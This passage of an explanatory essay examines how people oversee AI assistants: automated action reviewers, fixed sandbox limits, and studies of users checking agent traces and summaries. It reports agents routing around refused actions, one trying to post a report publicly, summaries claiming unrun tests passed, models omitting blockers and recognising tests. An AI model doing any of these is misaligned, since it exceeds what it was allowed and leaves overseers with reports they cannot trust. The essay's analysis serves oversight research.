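Coding assistants are more open. Claude Code users can print the automated reviewer's default rules, edit them, add actions it must never allow, and return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut. OpenAI has published the source code of Codex's reviewer. These controls are useful to programmers, but someone who connects a mailbox to a chat app is unlikely to look for a list of rules or edit it.

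For most people, the default setting therefore matters more than the options. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes as a user who had already chosen auto mode for all work. Vonk's reservation is that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to the old default, because the people who never thought about approval prompts were the ones clicking through them.

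After a refusal, an agent may also do something the user didn't intend. Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of its reviewer's refusals, which is convenient when the new route is safer. But the agent chooses the route, and the user may never learn about the refusal. In one incident inside Anthropic, a technical fault stopped Claude from uploading a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that and asked the user what to do. A refusal gives an agent the same reason to look for another route.

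Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for the quarter of sessions that start with approval prompts switched off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fixed rules and Meta's Sentinel

Deterministic enforcement, such as the data labels Microsoft recommends, avoids these errors of judgement. An automated reviewer can't offer the same certainty because, as Anthropic writes, "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". Trębacz and colleagues also don't expect systems such as Auto-review to provide deterministic guarantees.

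Fixed limits can also make many approvals unnecessary. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes a Microsoft agent that looks after cloud services. Microsoft moved control of the agent from the model to the software around it. The agent's authority lasts for one task, like the per-task grants described earlier. Microsoft argues that controls belong outside the agent's reach, and that the safest platform isn't the one with the most approval gates.

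Zhong and colleagues built a similar system for files, called YoloFS. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and requires the user's permission before the agent opens sensitive locations, such as those that store passwords. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes were still awaiting approval, so the user could reject them. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less input from the user.

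An email assistant could copy part of this by leaving messages in the drafts folder until the user reviews them. This works less well for a negotiation with a buyer, where each message depends on the buyer's last reply. Fixed limits can also fail if developers build them badly. Anthropic reports that many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in containment, its term for restricting what an agent can do.

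Meta's Sentinel combines fixed limits with approval. It runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming that Muse may be under attack. Muse never sees the user's real credentials and cannot override Sentinel, so Sentinel is harder to get around than a rule in Muse's own instructions.

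Meta also lets users set narrower limits than a general permission to act. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a permission can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. Fast Company Middle East reports that users can choose whether Muse may only read email or also send it. A read-only limit leaves little room for misinterpreting what the user meant.

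Meta's executives told Axios that they didn't want people to approve requests by reflex, so Muse asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. If Robb's Marketplace setting counted as permission to send, Sentinel's independence from Muse made no difference. Sheasha predicts that these safeguards will make Muse's mistakes much less frequent and much less damaging, but Meta gives no catch rate to compare with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

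The owner of the small company could use all three kinds of check. A fixed rule could block accounts data from going to anyone except the bookkeeper and the auditor, and an automated reviewer could handle routine actions. The assistant would then ask the owner to approve little except messages to the auditor, perhaps once a week. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% suggests that a rare prompt would get more attention than a frequent one. But even the 17% came from people answering prompts throughout a session, and nobody has measured how carefully someone reads a prompt that appears once a week.

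## Checking the assistant's work afterwards

Some mistakes get past both the user's approval and an automated reviewer, and the user's last chance to find them comes after the assistant has finished. The user can then inspect three things:

- The result is what now exists in each account, such as a calendar entry, an order or a sent email.
- The trace is the step-by-step record of what the assistant did.
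- The summary is the assistant's closing message, in which the model describes its own work.

### What each one can hide

Suppose the user in the birthday errand also asks the assistant to tell their brother Daniel when and where the dinner is. The assistant creates the right calendar entry and orders the right book, but it emails a client also named Daniel.

| What the user inspects | What it shows | What it can hide |
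|---|---|---|
| Result | The right date in the calendar and the right book in the shop | The misdirected email, unless the user also opens the mailbox |
| Trace | An email to the client's address | The importance of that line, which sits among dozens of harmless ones |
| Summary | "I've let Daniel know" | Which Daniel |

The results of this job are in three places, not one as they would be if it involved a single account, and nothing in the calendar or the shop points to the email. It is also hard to tell from the results what the assistant failed to do, because a message it never sent leaves nothing to look at.

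The trace covers all three accounts, but some parts of it are more reliable than others. The software around the model records each tool call as it happens. Many products mix these records with the model's own descriptions of its steps, which can be wrong.

### Three studies of people reading traces

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people find mistakes in the work of the browser agent Magentic-UI. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The assigned tasks involved shopping and looking things up on websites, not email or calendars.

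In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: add a pizza to a cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could watch, intervene and try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result.

The aquarium task went worst, with 10 of 12 attempts wrong. Most often, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. In the pizza task, one participant added two side dishes and believed the log when it showed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

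Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter ways to present a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist showing which of the task's requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. The full trace was still available.

| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
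|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Text with screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it shows that the agent visited the right page but not that it misread the page. However, each presentation had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference between presentations.

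For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist to the trace and compared it with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
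| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

Participants made only two more correct judgements with the new interface, 37 of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, so the whole gain came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. The new interface seems to have helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them.

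With so few participants, the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain, but the rise has a plausible explanation. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The tick made the agent's claim more convincing without adding evidence. The ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested avoids this problem by relying only on recorded tool calls.

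### Feeling careful, checking and finding the defect

A person can spend a long time checking and still not look at the thing that is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separate three kinds of oversight that are easy to confuse:

- Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were. The study measured it by asking them.
- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent.
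- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

In the study, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic test whose output explained the problem. In the other two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

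Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). For 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks they handed in with the defect still there, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Inactivity was not the main problem. These are the numbers of hidden-defect tasks in which participants reached each stage:

| Stage | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
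| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop came between the first two stages, because many people reran the supplied example or just asked the agent to check its work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

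The same applies to the email sent to the wrong Daniel. Asking the assistant "Did you tell Daniel?" would not reveal the mistake, because it would answer yes. The user has to look at the address the email was sent to.

Skill in the task itself helped people fix the hidden defects. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds for office work, a bookkeeper would review the company's accounts better than a frequent user of assistants who knows little about bookkeeping.

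### How accurate the assistant's own report is

Most people will read the assistant's summary of its work first, and some will read only that. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with records of what coding agents, mainly Claude Code, did in 5,851 sessions with developers working on their own projects.

On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical summary made four claims. A summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless. But a short summary gives the reader little sign of trouble. When the developer later changed or removed a session's code, the summary had left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than summaries of other sessions.

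Summaries also tended to drift towards the agent's original plan. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the steps in the plan, the trace and the summary into six types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated:

drift = (share of the summary's steps found in the plan, in order) − (share found in the trace, in order)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It then reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests. If its summary describes reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan but only two match the trace. The drift is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

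Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, so summaries did not generally favour the plan. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Summaries were therefore least like the trace when readers would most need to know what had changed. The measure compares only broad types of step, so it can show that the sequences differ, but not that a particular statement was false.

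Some statements lacked support. One agent reported "All tests pass" when its trace contained only text searches and no test run. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its trace had no such step. An email assistant could make the same kind of error by reporting that the auditor has the totals when it has only saved a draft.

How often this happens is unknown. An AI model judged 35.3% of the claims unsupported, but its verdicts agreed poorly with a human check of 99 claims, of which the model accepted 67% and the human 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. The human check doesn't give a general error rate either, because it covered only claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle.

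Newer models do not necessarily report on their work more fully. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

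Leaving out an obstacle is worse than leaving out a routine step. If the assistant can't find this year's totals and sends the auditor last year's, "I've sent the totals" is true but leaves out the one fact the owner needed. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, but those instructions don't automatically protect people who use the same models in another product.

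Test results may also make the models look better than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. A model that reports obstacles when it suspects a test might report them less often in ordinary work.

### Remedies for declining attention

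Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears away the skills that supervision needs. The argument goes back to Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the routine work, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when it fails.

They add a newer concern about training. If a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat approval as a sign of success, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. They propose this mechanism but don't show that it has happened.

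The paper lists remedies but tests none of them. The evidence for each comes from other work, and much of it concerns measuring attention, not improving it:

| Remedy | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The software inserts a known mistake and records whether the user catches it | Researchers have used them to measure attention, but apparently not to improve the supervision of assistants |
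| Tracking review time | The software looks for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Missed defects went with shorter tasks in the coding study, but warnings based on time appear untested |
| Deliberate friction | The user records a view before seeing the AI's, or answers a question before approving | Experiments on AI advice found less overreliance; the benefit for supervising agents is unproven |
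| Tracking requests for evidence | The software checks whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal |
| Comparing style with fatigue | The software checks whether the agent writes more confidently or skimmably as the user tires | New proposal |

Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers included a planted error, a dangerous command. Dissanayake and colleagues also planted hidden defects, and their results hint at how planted errors might improve checking. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They checked about as often, but more of their checks were relevant. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

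Any alertness prompted by an occasional planted error may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, since the second group had only six people.

Review time is informative but easy to misread. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but part of that difference must be time spent fixing the defect. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

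The case for friction is stronger. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accepted AI advice could reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may like systems that add friction less, which gives companies a reason not to build them. They also warn that employers could use attention records to judge staff, and that people may learn to score well on a measure without reviewing any better.

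Many of the other proposals, such as rotating reviewers and separating the reviewer from whoever benefits, suit an office better than a household. Someone who checks an assistant's work in their own mailbox has nobody to rotate with. Before reading the assistant's summary, they can still note what it should have done, which is a simple form of friction.

### A review of the birthday errand

Two more things could go wrong in the errand with the two Daniels. The assistant could miss the sister's email moving the dinner to Thursday the 17th, as in an earlier example, and it could start a free trial of the shop's paid membership to get the book delivered by Friday. Its summary might then read: "Dinner is in your calendar for Saturday the 19th at seven. The cookbook arrives on Friday the 18th, and I've let Daniel know."

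Before reading this, the user writes down what should now exist, which is one calendar entry, one order and one email to their brother. They then compare the summary with these records:

| Where to look | Record | Claim in the summary | What the user finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The sent message, with its full address, text and attachments | Daniel knows about the dinner | It went to the client |
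| Mailbox | The sister's latest message | The dinner is on Saturday | She moved it to Thursday |
| Calendar | The entry, with its date, time and guest list | The dinner is in the calendar | The entry is there, on the wrong day |
| Shop | The order, with its edition, quantity, address and delivery date | The book arrives on Friday | It does, a day after the dinner |
| Shop | The account's memberships and upcoming charges | None | A free trial that will become a paid membership |
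| Assistant | The steps in the trace that changed something | Three changes | Four changes |

It makes sense to open the sent message first, because a mistake there is the hardest to undo and a quick apology may help. The sister's latest message is the most useful check on the rest, because it shows that the calendar entry is wrong and that the book will be late. Comparing the calendar with the summary would not reveal the error, since both contain the same wrong date.

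The user can skip the searches and page views in the trace and read only the few steps that changed something. The fourth of these leads to the membership. If the assistant used the shop's website instead of a connector, the shop's own account page is better evidence than a trace of clicks.

The records in the mailbox, calendar and shop are useful because the services, not the model, write them. However, they are not completely independent, because an assistant with permission to delete email could remove a message from the sent folder. The trace should still show that it sent the message.

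This review might take five minutes, a large part of the time the assistant saved. For routine errands, a user could look only at sent messages and payments, and open the original email when a date or an amount matters. With this shorter check, the user would find the misdirected email and, if they opened the sister's latest message, the wrong date. They would not notice the membership until the first charge.

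The user can now move the calendar entry, cancel the trial and perhaps pay for faster delivery. They can also write to their brother, but the client already knows where the family is having dinner.
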